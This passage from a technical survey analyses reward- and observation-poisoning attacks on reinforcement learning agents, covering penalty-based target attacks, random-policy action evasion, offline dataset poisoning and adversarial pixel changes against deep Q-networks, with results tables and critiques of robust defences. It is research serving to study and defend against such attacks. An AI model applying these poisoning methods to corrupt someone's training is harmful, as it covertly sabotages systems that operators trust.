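In the CartPole example, a penalty of 5 was enough because the rival policy departed from the target on 30% of steps. If another policy could keep the pole up while departing on only 10%, it would lose 250 points to penalties and still score 250, compared with 10 for the target. The attacker would need a penalty above 9.8 to make this policy worse than the target. With a penalty of 5, the agent might learn to agree with the target on 90% of steps and never drop the pole. Its average action distance would be only 0.1, so the attack would look successful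 by that measure even though the attacker wanted the pole to fall.

Xu and Singh varied the penalty $\Delta$ in MountainCar and HalfCheetah. With a very small penalty, the agent sometimes stayed about as far from the target as it would have without an attack, which suggests that the target was no longer the best policy. With a somewhat larger but still low penalty, the agent learned the target, but less closely than with higher penalties. Above that range, raising the penalty doesn't reliably raise or lower the total change the attacker makes to the rewards, because the agent departs from the target less often but each departure requires a larger change.

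An attacker who doesn't know the environment would therefore do better to overestimate the penalty needed, although this makes the attack easier to notice.

### Whether the agent can learn the altered environment

Xu and Singh explicitly assume that the learner can learn the altered environment. As printed, the assumption only requires that suitable values of $\delta$ and $p$ exist. Any environment meets it with $\delta = 1$, because no distance exceeds 1. The assumption supports the argument only if it holds for small values.

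They give two reasons to expect that it will. The penalty arrives immediately after the action that causes it, so the agent doesn't have to trace it back through many steps. With continuous actions, the agent can also learn from the penalty whether each small adjustment was in the right direction. In their experiments, the average distance from the target did fall as training went on. This supports the assumption for the tasks they tested, but it isn't independent evidence for a theory that already assumes the distance will fall.

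Learning the altered environment can take far too long in the five-state row studied by Zhang and colleagues, because an agent that has learned to move right almost never visits the leftmost state, the only one where the target policy moves left. Xu and Singh named their attack the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' terms, because the penalty for a given action in a given state stays the same throughout training, even though the total penalty falls as the agent learns to follow the target policy.

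Average action distance wouldn't reveal the failure. Even without an attack, an agent that always moves right takes the target action at almost every step, so its average distance is close to zero even though it hasn't learned the one action the attacker wanted to teach it.

Learning can also fail because of how the agent represents its environment. In the earlier one-step linear example, accurate rewards for the target action, whose feature is 0.5, keep leading the learner back to the other action, whose feature is 1. Here the learner fits its single weight by least squares and takes the action with the higher estimated reward. A penalty of 3 changes the other action's reward from 1 to −2. The learner prefers the target only while its estimated weight is negative, which requires at least one of these false rewards for every eight accurate ones. It therefore returns to the other action about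 once every nine steps. The attacker changes the reward by an average of a third of a point per step, and no penalty, however large, would bring this average below a quarter.

A deep network can represent far more reward functions than this learner can. But the attacker doesn't know which network the agent uses, so it can't check whether the agent can fit the altered rewards.

### Where the target policy comes from

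The attacker needs a complete target policy before training starts. Xu and Singh's random targets require no knowledge of the environment, but their medium and expert targets came from training an agent and saving its policy at suitable points. In HalfCheetah, the medium target scores 5,947 and the expert target 12,766.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attacker knows nothing about the environment. Someone who can train an agent to score 12,766 in HalfCheetah has access to HalfCheetah or a good copy of it, and could use that access to estimate how large the penalty must be. The attack itself does not use such knowledge, so an attacker might instead get the policy from someone else, but whoever produced it must have had experience of the task.

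The same is true of more purposeful targets, such as the backwards-running HalfCheetah that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained on modified rewards. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks on fixed datasets, likewise assumes that the attacker can train an agent beforehand.

Some harmful targets are simple enough to write by hand, such as showing every user the attacker's product in the recommender example. An attacker with such a target needs no simulator, so the black-box description fits this case best.

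If an expert target is already the best policy under the true rewards, any penalty keeps it the best. An experiment with such a target therefore tests whether the attacker can steer an agent towards one good policy among many, but provides little evidence about whether a penalty can override the true reward. Xu and Singh reply that a high-scoring policy can still behave in ways the operator doesn't want, and that its high score makes the attack harder to notice.

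### Later versions, including attacks on fixed datasets

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used the linear penalty as a baseline in 2026. Their own attack replaces it with false rewards that fit the learner's features, which deals directly with the problem in the one-step example. The success rates given earlier are for this attack, so they don't measure how often the linear penalty works in cases that the test classifies as robust.

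The attacker can also accept several actions in each state, which can make an attack possible when the agent can't be made to learn the exact target policy. All the acceptable policies have to visit the same states. Otherwise the agent may follow one of them into a state where the attacker can no longer control it, and the attacker has to test each policy separately.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment would have to use estimates to test whether it is vulnerable. To see how much errors in those estimates matter, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added noise to artificial linear environments with 20 states and five actions. At the highest level of noise in the rewards, the test still correctly classified 98% of clearly vulnerable environments and 100% of clearly robust ones, but only 60% of borderline ones. Errors in the features were more serious, and even small ones often reversed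 the result.

Other successors attack offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) adapted the altered reward function to this setting in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm but needs access to the whole dataset.

The penalty attack requires few reward changes online mainly because an agent that learns the target behaviour stops taking the actions that the attacker has to penalise. An offline attacker loses this advantage. The dataset contains the same actions however the agent responds, so the attacker must make all the changes before training begins. If few of the recorded actions are close to the target, penalising all the others means changing most of the data.

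The assumption about the learner also changes. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions the dataset doesn't cover because they can't test the results. Xu, Gumaste and Singh therefore assume the learner finds nearly the best policy among those the data supports. An attacker can't rely on such a learner to adopt a target policy the data doesn't support, however attractive the false rewards make it.

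Their method, the policy contrast attack, has three steps:

1. The attacker flips the sign of every reward in the dataset and trains an agent on the result, which gives a bad policy that the data supports.
2. It trains a set of good policies, five in the main experiments.
3. It raises the rewards of recorded actions close to the bad policy's choices and replaces the rewards of actions close to the good policies' choices with a low value. Where the two overlap, it raises the reward.

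The bonus is largest at the bad policy's action and falls linearly to zero at a set distance. Xu, Gumaste and Singh took this shape from the online attack because it helps the agent converge on the bad policy. They used a flat low reward for the good policies, since the agent only has to learn to do something else.

The attacker uses the bad policy only as a means of lowering the agent's score, so the experiments don't measure how closely the agent copies it. With the same total budget as flipping 30% of the rewards at random, the attack lowered the normalised score on one Walker2d dataset from 80.2 to 31.9. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the score fell only from 91.0 to 76.2. The attacker and the learner used different algorithms in every test.

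Later offline work has moved away from a fixed penalty for each action. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that rigid limits on each data point make earlier attacks inefficient. *CS-GBA* (2026) targets a specific action, but only in states that contain a trigger. Its attacker alters at most about 5% of the dataset and may change the recorded states and actions as well as the rewards.

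## How closely trained agents follow the target

A policy teaching attack can succeed in four senses. The agent may take target actions during training, its final policy may match the target, it may stay close to the target after the attacker stops changing rewards, or its true score may fall. An attack can succeed in one sense and fail in another. For example, an agent that explores a lot takes many non-target actions during training even if its underlying policy matches the target, and an agent that perfectly copies an expert target loses no true score.

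Sun and colleagues measured how often or how closely the agent's actions matched the target during training, as did Xu and Singh. Xu and Singh chose this measure because deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't specify which policy to keep when training ends, so practitioners choose one by their own criteria. Under attack, an operator who keeps the version with the highest recorded score will probably pick one that follows the target, because that score comes from the false rewards. If the target performs badly, an operator who retests saved versions with accurate rewards may pick an early one that the poisoning had barely affected.

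Xu and Singh also recorded what happened when the attacker ran out of budget. Neither paper gives the agents' true scores in its targeted tests. The experiments that measured damage to the score, including those by Xu and colleagues, used untargeted attacks.

### Always going right

Sun and colleagues tested the targeted version of VA2C-P on CartPole and LunarLander with ten random seeds. In both tasks the target policy was "always going to the right", and they measured the share of all the learner's actions that matched it. The attack led the learner to the target policy with relatively little attack power, whether the attacker altered rewards, states or actions.

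In CartPole, an agent that picks actions at random pushes right half the time, as does one that balances the pole well. In LunarLander, which has four actions, a random agent picks the target action 25% of the time. Picking the target action 50% of the time would therefore mean the attack had made no progress in CartPole but had a clear effect in LunarLander.

For comparison, the researchers adapted Behzadan and Munir's attack on DQN, which slightly changes each observation to make the target action look better. It failed in most cases, even with much more attack power. The researchers explain that such a change may raise the target action's probability to 0.51, which is enough to make a DQN agent take it, but a policy-gradient agent still chooses something else 49% of the time. VA2C-P outperformed this attack, but that is a low standard because the attack was designed for a different kind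 of learner.

A neural network can easily learn a target policy that takes the same action in every state, because it doesn't have to tell states apart. Its last layer normally adds a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the state, to each action's score. Raising the bias for "right" makes that action more likely in every state. If two actions start out equally likely, raising one score by 3 gives that action a probability of 95%. False rewards from different states all push this bias in the same direction, so their effects add up.

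The agent also tries the target action in every state from the beginning, so the attacker doesn't have to lead it anywhere first, as the attacker must in Zhang and colleagues' five-state row.

The CartPole target, always pushing right, is difficult in one respect. It drops the pole within about ten steps, so the attacker has to overcome the reward for balancing it. The test shows that VA2C-P can do this, but not that it can teach an agent to take different actions in different states.

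### Random, medium and expert targets

Xu and Singh criticised constant targets as naive and instead used the random, medium and expert policies described earlier. They ran each experiment ten times. The table gives the average action distance over all of training, first without an attack and then with one. Double DQN and dueling DQN are variants of DQN that estimate action values more reliably.

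| Task (learner) | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (double DQN) | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole (dueling DQN) | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper (DDPG) | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d (SAC) | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack reduced the trained agent's distance from the target in all twelve cases, each time by more than the reported uncertainty. The reduction varied from 97% for Acrobot with a random target to 45% for CartPole with an expert target and 34% for Walker2d with a medium target. In MountainCar with a DQN variant and HalfCheetah with TD3, the distance was also small when the penalty was large enough.

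The medium and expert targets in the table came from a different algorithm than the one under attack. In Walker2d, for instance, TD3 produced the targets and SAC was the victim. The agreement between the trained agents and their targets therefore can't be explained by one algorithm producing similar policies each time it runs.

In every task, agents followed the random target most closely. Xu and Singh describe these targets only as randomly generated. If they are networks with random weights, they may choose nearly the same action in most states, and would then be almost as easy to teach as "always go right". In that case, the medium and expert results are the better test of whether an attacker can teach a policy that responds to its surroundings.

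### What distances of 0.24 and 0.33 mean

In CartPole, an action either matches the target or doesn't, so a distance of 0.24 means that agents attacked with the expert target departed from it on 24% of training steps. Unattacked agents departed from it on 44%, and an agent choosing at random would do so on 50%. If an attacked agent's departures were independent and equally likely at every step, it would have about a 6% chance of following the target for ten steps in a row.

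Disagreeing with the target may have little effect on how the cart behaves. Two agents can both keep the pole up while pushing left and right in a different order, which would explain why unattacked agents agreed with a perfect-scoring target only slightly more often than chance. An attacked agent can likewise disagree with the target on a quarter of its steps and still balance the pole. In other tasks, a few wrong actions could ruin an episode.

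With continuous actions, a scaled distance of 0.33 measures the size of the error, not the fraction of actions that were wrong. An action in Walker2d consists of six torques, each between −1 and 1, so the largest possible distance between two actions is $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. A scaled distance of 0.33 corresponds to about 1.6. If all six torques are off by the same amount, each is off by 0.66, a third of its range. The same distance could also come from one torque that is off by 1.6 and five that are correct.

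For comparison, two Walker2d actions drawn uniformly at random are about 0.4 apart on average, so the attacked agents' actions were only loosely similar to the medium target's over training as a whole. The distance alone doesn't show whether they walked like the target, because a walker may stay upright after a large error in one joint but fall after a small error in another. The medium target scores 2,426 and the expert target 4,622, so the attacked agents' true scores would have helped show how similar the behaviour was.

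### What the averages hide

An average distance of 0.24 over training could come from an agent whose distance was 0.44 in the first half and 0.04 in the second, or from one that stayed at 0.24 throughout. The first agent ends up with almost the target policy, while the second still departs from it on about a quarter of its steps. Training logs for HalfCheetah and MountainCar show the distance falling over time, which is closer to the first pattern. Xu and Singh give no such logs for CartPole or Walker2d, where the averages were highest.

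The average also depends on how long training lasts. Suppose an agent's distance is 0.5 for its first 100,000 steps and 0.05 from then on. Its average is 0.275 after 200,000 steps and 0.125 after 600,000, even though its policy did not change between those points.

Some of the distance comes from deliberate exploration, but the Acrobot results suggest that exploration contributes little in that environment. Acrobot has three actions, so a random action is a non-target action two-thirds of the time. With the random target, the average distance was 0.02, so at most about 3% of the agent's actions were random. If the learner explored equally often with the other targets, exploration accounts for no more than 0.02 of the distances of 0.08 and 0.09. The rest comes from slower learning or lasting disagreement with the target.

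Similarity between good policies can make an attack look more successful than it was. Without an attack, Acrobot agents took the expert target's action on 67% of steps and the random target's action on 32%, about the rate expected by chance. The attack raised agreement with the expert target to 91%, so most of that agreement existed without it. Xu and Singh note that unattacked agents also move closer to medium and expert targets as they train, and suggest that high-scoring policies have something in common.

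Hopper and Walker2d show the opposite pattern. On average, their unattacked agents are further from the medium and expert targets than from the random ones, possibly because trained walkers often push their torques to the limits, while random policies may stay near the middle of the range. An action at the exact middle, with every torque at zero, is never more than 0.5 away from any other action.

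Results also varied between runs, especially in CartPole. The reported uncertainty was ±0.10 for the expert target and ±0.08 for the random one, compared with ±0.01 in every Acrobot case. These figures are for the mean of ten runs, so single runs vary more. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the standard deviation between runs with the expert target was about 0.14, and eight runs near 0.06 and two near 0.32 would produce roughly the mean and uncertainty reported for the random target. An attacker who gets only one chance would care more about how often runs reach the target than about the average, but neither paper reports this.

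In all these tasks, the state is a short list of numbers. Neither paper tests targeted attacks on Atari games, where the network must also learn to interpret pixels, so the distances above are weak evidence about agents that learn from images.

### When the attacker's budget runs out

In the runs where Xu and Singh capped the total perturbation, training continued after the attacker reached the cap. In MountainCar, where the penalty was 3, the highest cap allowed 72,000 points of change over 240,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, where the penalty was 50, the highest cap lasts through all of training only if the average distance stays at or below 0.15.

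At these caps, agents under the penalty-only attack approached the target quickly and stayed near it for a long time. Some drifted slowly away late in training but remained closer than unattacked agents. The drift was quicker under the greedy and neighbourhood attacks, and some of those agents ended up further from the target than they would have without an attack.

According to the researchers, an agent that has learned most of the target actions rarely tries others, so it takes a long time to collect enough accurate rewards to correct its estimates.

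A simple Q-learner can be slow to unlearn a false penalty. Suppose it keeps a table of values, moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards every new result, and has learned a false penalty of 3 for one action. It needs 33 accurate rewards for that action to reduce the error below 0.1. If it has three actions and picks one at random 10% of the time, it tries the penalized action about once every 30 visits to the state, so the correction takes about 1,000 visits. It can switch back earlier if that action is much better than the target action.

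The explanation leaves out the replay buffer. Both learners in these experiments, a DQN variant and TD3, store past steps and keep learning from them, so false rewards can still affect the agent after the attacker has stopped. A buffer of a million steps, a common size, would hold every false reward until the end of a 600,000-step run. PPO discards its batches after using them and might recover faster, unless it has stopped trying other actions. An experiment could empty the buffer when the attack ends to separate the effect of stored false rewards from the effect of no longer trying other actions.

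The capped runs also allow little time to see whether the effect of a penalty-only attack wears off. If the average distance in MountainCar were 0.12 during the attack, the budget would last for 200,000 steps and leave 40,000 for recovery. The greedy attack uses up the same budget after 24,000 steps and leaves 216,000. Without a cap, the greedy attack brought agents about as close to the target as the penalty-only attack did. The capped comparison therefore shows which attack uses a limited budget better, but a fair test of persistence would stop both attacks at the same point and train the agents for equally long afterwards.

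### The Swimmer comparison

In Swimmer, the penalty-only attack was about as effective as VA2C-P and about 50 times faster. To avoid weakening VA2C-P by reimplementing it, Xu and Singh ran both attacks in Sun and colleagues' code, which supports only constant targets. The attack power was 0.5. The penalty-only attack used a penalty of 1 and had to stop whenever a further change would exceed the limit.

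VA2C-P had access to the learner's parameters and algorithm, while Xu and Singh's penalty-only attack used neither. They therefore call the comparison unfair to their attack, which they also designed for different limits.

Those limits were loose because a good policy in Swimmer earns less than 0.5 per step on average, so the attacker could change every reward by more than the policy earns. With a penalty of 1, the change at each step equals the action distance, so the limit has no effect once the distance in a batch falls below 0.5. The comparison suggests that knowing the learner's parameters helps little when the target is a constant action and the attacker can make large changes. That knowledge might matter more under tighter limits or with a target that depends on the state.

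### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2023 experiments with the same learners. The 2025 journal version is by the same two researchers. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used the penalty-only attack as a baseline but tested it on a different learner. Their targets, such as running backwards in HalfCheetah, are a harder test in one way, because they depend on the state and conflict with the true reward. But the group compared network weights, so their results are not directly comparable with action distances.

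Some evidence about final policies comes from attacks that aren't limited to changing rewards. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an attacker that alters the agent's actions during training with DDPG, PPO or TD3, on tasks such as moving a slider along a rail and steering a vehicle on a plane. With PPO and TD3, the trained policy's similarity to the target could exceed 98%, and its reward converged to the target's. Deep learners can therefore adopt a target almost completely in very simple tasks, although this attacker doesn't have to work through the reward.

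*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) also reports a final policy that matches the target. Its attacker changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities and doesn't know the environment's dynamics. The only test environment is a maze, and the paper leaves open whether the method converges in general.

Wu and colleagues report that, on Atari, the targeted version of Sarkar and colleagues' attack on DQN produced the target action in 75% of the states the attacker had chosen. This figure covers only those states, whereas the action distance averages over every training step, so the two measures could show very different levels of agreement with the target for the same agent.

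## Lowering the score without a target

An attacker who only wants an agent to do badly must still choose which bad behaviour to teach it, so Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks harder than targeted ones. They argue that, without knowledge of the environment, finding the worst behaviour is as hard as the agent's own learning problem. The attacker must then lead the agent to that behaviour, which is as hard as a policy teaching attack if all policies are about equally hard to teach.

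Xu and colleagues argue, in effect, that the attacker doesn't need to search for the worst policy, because in most tasks a policy drawn at random is bad enough. In HalfCheetah, for example, a good policy scores about 12,000, while random torques hardly move the robot forward. The attacker can therefore draw a policy before training starts and build the attack around it without knowing anything about the task.

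An attacker who wants the lowest possible score still has to search for a policy that produces it, but one who is content with a large drop can pick a policy at random. The agent must still be able to learn that policy with little poisoning. The test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues classifies some target policies as needing a lot of poisoning, and an attacker who picks at random can't tell whether the chosen policy is one of them.

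### Penalising random actions

Xu and colleagues compare three attacks, each with a cap on the number of rewards it may change:

- **Random-time attack (the baseline).** At each step, the attacker changes the reward by a fixed amount with a fixed probability, whatever the agent did.
- **Action evasion.** The attacker draws a random policy and subtracts Δ whenever the agent takes the action that this policy would choose.
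- **Action inducing.** The attacker draws a random policy and subtracts Δ whenever the agent takes any other action.

With continuous actions, those within a set radius of each other count as the same. The printed formula for action inducing has a sign error that would turn the penalty into a bonus, but it is a penalty in the accompanying text and theorem. With discrete actions, the attack is the same as the penalty-only attack described earlier, but with a random target.

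A maze shows when each attack fails. Suppose the only route to the exit takes ten steps. Action evasion penalises one random direction out of four in every square, so it has a 94% chance of penalising at least one step of the route and trapping an agent that avoids every penalised move. But the route contains only 2.5 penalised steps on average, so if the reward for exiting is larger than 2.5 penalties, the agent usually does better by taking the route anyway.

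Without walls, action evasion fails even with a huge penalty, because the agent can walk around any forbidden move and loses only a few steps. Action inducing works better there because it leaves only one random direction unpenalised in each square, and following these directions soon takes the agent round in a loop.

However, action inducing penalises three-quarters of an untrained agent's moves, compared with a quarter for action evasion. An attacker that can change only a few rewards may therefore reach its limit before the agent has learned the random directions.

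The random-time attack lowers or raises the reward for every action by the same amount on average, so it can only change how much the agent gains or loses from longer episodes. In HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the best policy doesn't change. In CartPole, a penalty of 5 has to hit more than 20% of steps before it outweighs the reward of 1 per step for staying up. In MountainCar, a penalty makes finishing quickly even more valuable. Xu and colleagues tried both penalties and bonuses for this baseline and reported whichever did more damage.

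### What happened in Hopper

The experiments covered four tasks with discrete actions and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs for each setting. The baseline usually had little effect, while action evasion and action inducing usually caused a large drop in score. The most detailed results are for Hopper, where the attacker could change a reward by up to 25. The table gives the true score of the best policy found in training, averaged over the runs. Without an attack, this score was 3,502 for TD3 and 3,496 for SAC.

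| Learner | Share of steps corrupted | Random-time | Action evasion | Action inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| TD3 | 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| TD3 | 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| TD3 | 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |
| SAC | 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| SAC | 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| SAC | 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| SAC | 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

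Over 600,000 training steps, action evasion had a moderate effect on TD3 with 3,000 false rewards and almost completely stopped it from learning with 6,000. The attack required more false rewards against SAC. Action inducing did less damage to both learners when it poisoned 2% of steps than when it poisoned 1%, so a larger budget doesn't reliably help the attacker.

Xu and colleagues tested the agent with accurate rewards after every epoch, a fixed stretch of training, and judged the attack by the highest score. This measure is strict because the attack succeeds only if every tested policy is bad, including those from before the poison took effect and after the budget ran out. If an agent reached 3,500 once and then collapsed, the attack would count as a failure. Sun and colleagues used an average over training, which also falls when an attack only delays learning.

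It is less clear why action evasion did so well. In Hopper its radius was 2, or 0.58 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is wide enough to cover every possible action if the random policy keeps its torques near zero. In that case, the attacker would penalise every action and spend the whole budget early in training, so the attack would differ from the baseline mainly in its timing. A baseline that penalised the first 6,000 steps regardless of the action would show how much the choice of actions matters.

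Neither attack is best in every case. Action evasion was much more effective against DDPG in HalfCheetah, and action inducing was more effective against a dueling DQN in MountainCar. An attacker who knows nothing about the task has to choose one before seeing any results.

Both attacks failed in LunarLander with a dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues suggest that this learner may violate their assumption that the agent learns efficiently. An inefficient learner would keep taking penalised actions and use up the attacker's budget. The attacker can falsify rewards on 1% of the 120,000 steps, or 1,200 steps. An agent choosing at random among the four actions would exhaust this budget in about 4,800 steps under action evasion and 1,600 under action inducing, after which all rewards would be accurate.

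### The comparison with VA2C-P

In their Swimmer comparison, described earlier, Xu and colleagues ran action evasion and the black-box version of VA2C-P against PPO for 600 episodes, under loose limits. They measured the average score over all of training:

| Attack | Average score | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.07 | – |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 | 7,049.5 seconds |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 | 135.7 seconds |
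| Action evasion, medium policy | 7.08 | – |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 | – |

With the medium and expert policies, the attacker penalises actions that a competent agent would take. This did more damage in most of the other tasks as well, but it requires the attacker to know something about the task.

The result supports the idea that an attacker can do a lot of harm without searching for the worst behaviour. But it comes from a single task and from a learner that was doing poorly anyway, since Xu and colleagues' implementations reached much higher scores in Swimmer. The comparison also doesn't use the best-policy measure, so some of the damage may only be slower learning.

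### Flipping the sign of every reward

Reversing the sign of every reward also means the attacker doesn't have to search for bad behaviour, but it has to keep changing rewards even after the agent has learned to behave badly. With a budget of 1% of steps, the attacker can flip rewards only for the first 1% of training. Flipping the same number at random throughout training would do no better on average, because the expected reward for every action would still be 98% of its true value.

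Xu and colleagues tested the attack with this budget:

| Task and learner | No attack | Random-time | Reward flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 | 7,463 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 | 7,603 |

Flipping was about as weak as the baseline. In HalfCheetah, the baseline can't change which policy is best, so its effect there must come from noise that slows learning.

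The weakness matters because a defence that survives only weak attacks may offer little protection. Xu and colleagues make this criticism of *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which tested its robust learner by flipping rewards. That learner, filtered policy gradient, builds on the natural policy gradient, which fits a linear model to the returns and uses it to update the policy. The filtered version looks for data points that pull the model unusually hard in one direction, discards some of them and fits the model again.

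The criticism is only partly fair, because Zhang and colleagues' attacker did more than flip the signs of rewards. In 1% of episodes, it also multiplied the rewards by up to 64, using the factor that did the most damage to each learner. Ordinary trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, failed completely in all the MuJoCo tasks they tested, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO without an attack. Each result comes from three runs.

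If the attacker picks the episodes at random and multiplies by $m$, the average reward the agent receives is the true reward times

$$0.99 - 0.01m$$

A plain flip, with $m = 1$, leaves 98% of the true reward on average, and TRPO withstood factors of 1, 2 and 4 in Humanoid, the hardest task. At $m = 64$ the average is still positive, so the damage probably comes from the enormous noise. At $m = 100$ the average is slightly negative, and HalfCheetah learned to run backwards with TRPO but still ran forwards with the filtered learner.

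These tests provide less evidence about attacks with moderate changes, because the filter detected more of the false data as the factor grew. A penalty of 25 in Hopper is far smaller than 64 times a typical reward, and it depends consistently on the agent's actions.

The theory also defines corruption by episode rather than by step. An attacker who changes the rewards at 1% of steps, spread evenly, alters about ten rewards in each 1,000-step episode and so corrupts every episode. Even if only 1% of episodes are corrupted, the guarantee is too weak to be useful at a discount factor of 0.99. With every other factor set to 1, the upper bound on the loss is about 3,160, while the largest possible return is 100.

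### Later robust learners

Some later work has used stronger attackers. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains attackers to lower the learner's true reward by corrupting 40% of steps. Testing only a random attack would have greatly overstated the protection of one robust algorithm, which discards the highest and lowest rewards for each action before averaging. On a bandit (a task with a single state) with five actions, its regret was 32 under a random attack but 83 against an attacker trained to defeat it. Its ordinary counterpart did only slightly worse, with a regret of 88 against an attacker trained to defeat that algorithm.

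Action evasion creates a similar problem for averages of this kind. The attacker may corrupt only 1% of all rewards, but every reward for the penalised action is false until the budget runs out. Discarding extreme values doesn't help if none of them are accurate. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) avoids this case by assuming that every step has the same probability of being corrupt, and that this probability is below one half.

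The trained attackers had less success against the ordinary natural policy gradient in a 5 × 5 grid, where its score fell from 242 to 229. PPO's score on a three-dimensional navigation task, learned from images, fell from 124 to 84, although the attackers had trained against other learners. The researchers did not test the filtered policy gradient.

Two defences from 2023 assume an attacker who responds to the learner. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic test their defence in three environments and prove that defences that ignore the structure of the attack keep losing reward at a constant rate against an adaptive attacker. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bouhaddi and Adi train an agent in several environments and raise an alarm if rewards vary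 too much between them. An attacker who shifted the rewards equally in every environment would not change this variance. Bouhaddi and Adi mention experimental results but report none.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust learners, includes PPO trained on HalfCheetah with several levels of reward disturbance. The results suggest that such training may even improve scores in an undisturbed environment. In offline learning, Xu, Gumaste and Singh found that an earlier robust method had been tested only against random attacks, and that their own attack was much more efficient.

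Sign flipping is still used. For example, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) attacks a wireless network controller that uses SAC and earns reward for the network's data rate. The attacker either flips the sign of rewards that reach a threshold or scales them down. Raising the threshold made the attacks rarer and less harmful. At a threshold of 1.8, scaling suppressed learning more than sign flipping did, even though it changes each reward by less.

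The proposed defence clips rewards to between −2 and 2 and discards any that lie more than two standard deviations from the running mean. It kept the data rate higher and more stable under reversal, but the paper doesn't show how it performs against scaling. If an attacker halves a reward of 1.8, clipping leaves the resulting 0.9 unchanged, and the filter removes it only if rewards normally vary very little.

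## Poisoning what the agent observes

In observation poisoning, the attacker changes what the agent sees during training, such as the pixels of a game frame or the readings for a cart's position and speed. Clipping and filtering rewards give no protection against this attack because it leaves every reward unchanged.

### How a false observation reaches the learner

Changing a reward shifts a deep Q-learner's target by the same amount, whatever network the agent uses. The next observation $s'$ enters the target through the term $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so the effect of altering it depends on how much the network's value estimates change in response.

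Networks that take images as input can respond strongly to small changes in many pixels. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of 25,600 pixel values (four 80 × 80 frames) by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 brightness levels. Moving every pixel up or down by 0.004 at random typically changes the sum by about 0.006. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel in the direction that raises the sum, which increases it by 1.02, about 160 times as much. With four inputs, as in CartPole, knowing the weights only doubles the typical change.

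*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) isolates what an attacker can do through the neural network alone. The attacker can only append a message to the agent's observation, a set of numbers that depends only on the current state. The paper proves that these messages have no influence on a tabular learner whose table starts out the same for every message. Each state always arrives with the same message, so the learner still updates one row per state, and the attacker decides only which row. A neural network shares weights across states, so a message in one state can disturb what the agent has learned about another.

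They also proved that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, although the attacker may slow it down. If the attacker falsifies rewards instead, the same guarantee helps the attacker, because the learner will find the policy that is best under the false rewards.

An attacker who can overwrite observations could also reverse the sign of all four CartPole readings throughout training, so that a pole leaning left appears to lean right. The agent learns to balance the pole, its rewards are accurate and its scores look normal. Once the attack stops, the agent pushes the wrong way. A tabular learner would make the same mistake, so the attack doesn't rely on a neural network being sensitive to small input changes, but it does require large changes to the observations. In the video game attacks described below, the attacker can make only small changes.

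### Making a deep Q-network choose the target action

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, designed an attack for an outsider who can change the pixels of a game but not the score. The attacker knows the format of the inputs, the reward function and roughly how often the DQN refreshes the older copy of its network. It doesn't know the network's weights or exact architecture. The attack has four steps:

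1. The attacker trains a DQN on rewards of its own choosing, which gives the target policy.
2. It creates a replica of the victim's network, starting from random weights.
3. Before the victim sees each new frame, the attacker looks up the target action and finds a small change to the pixels that makes the replica rate this action highest.
4. It trains the replica on the altered frame and passes the frame to the victim.

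For the third step, the researchers considered two methods developed against image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, as in the example above. The Jacobian saliency map method finds and changes the most influential pixels.

They tested the attack on a version of Pong with three actions. First, they took 100 observations at several points in training and altered them to try to make the network prefer a different action. The saliency method always succeeded, while the gradient-sign method's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training. More than 70% of the altered frames also affected a second network, which supports using a replica. But the second network had a similar architecture and had trained on the same stored experience, which makes transfer easier.

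In the main experiment, the attacker's reward was the game score with its sign reversed, so the target policy was trained to lose. The attacker used the saliency method on every frame. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

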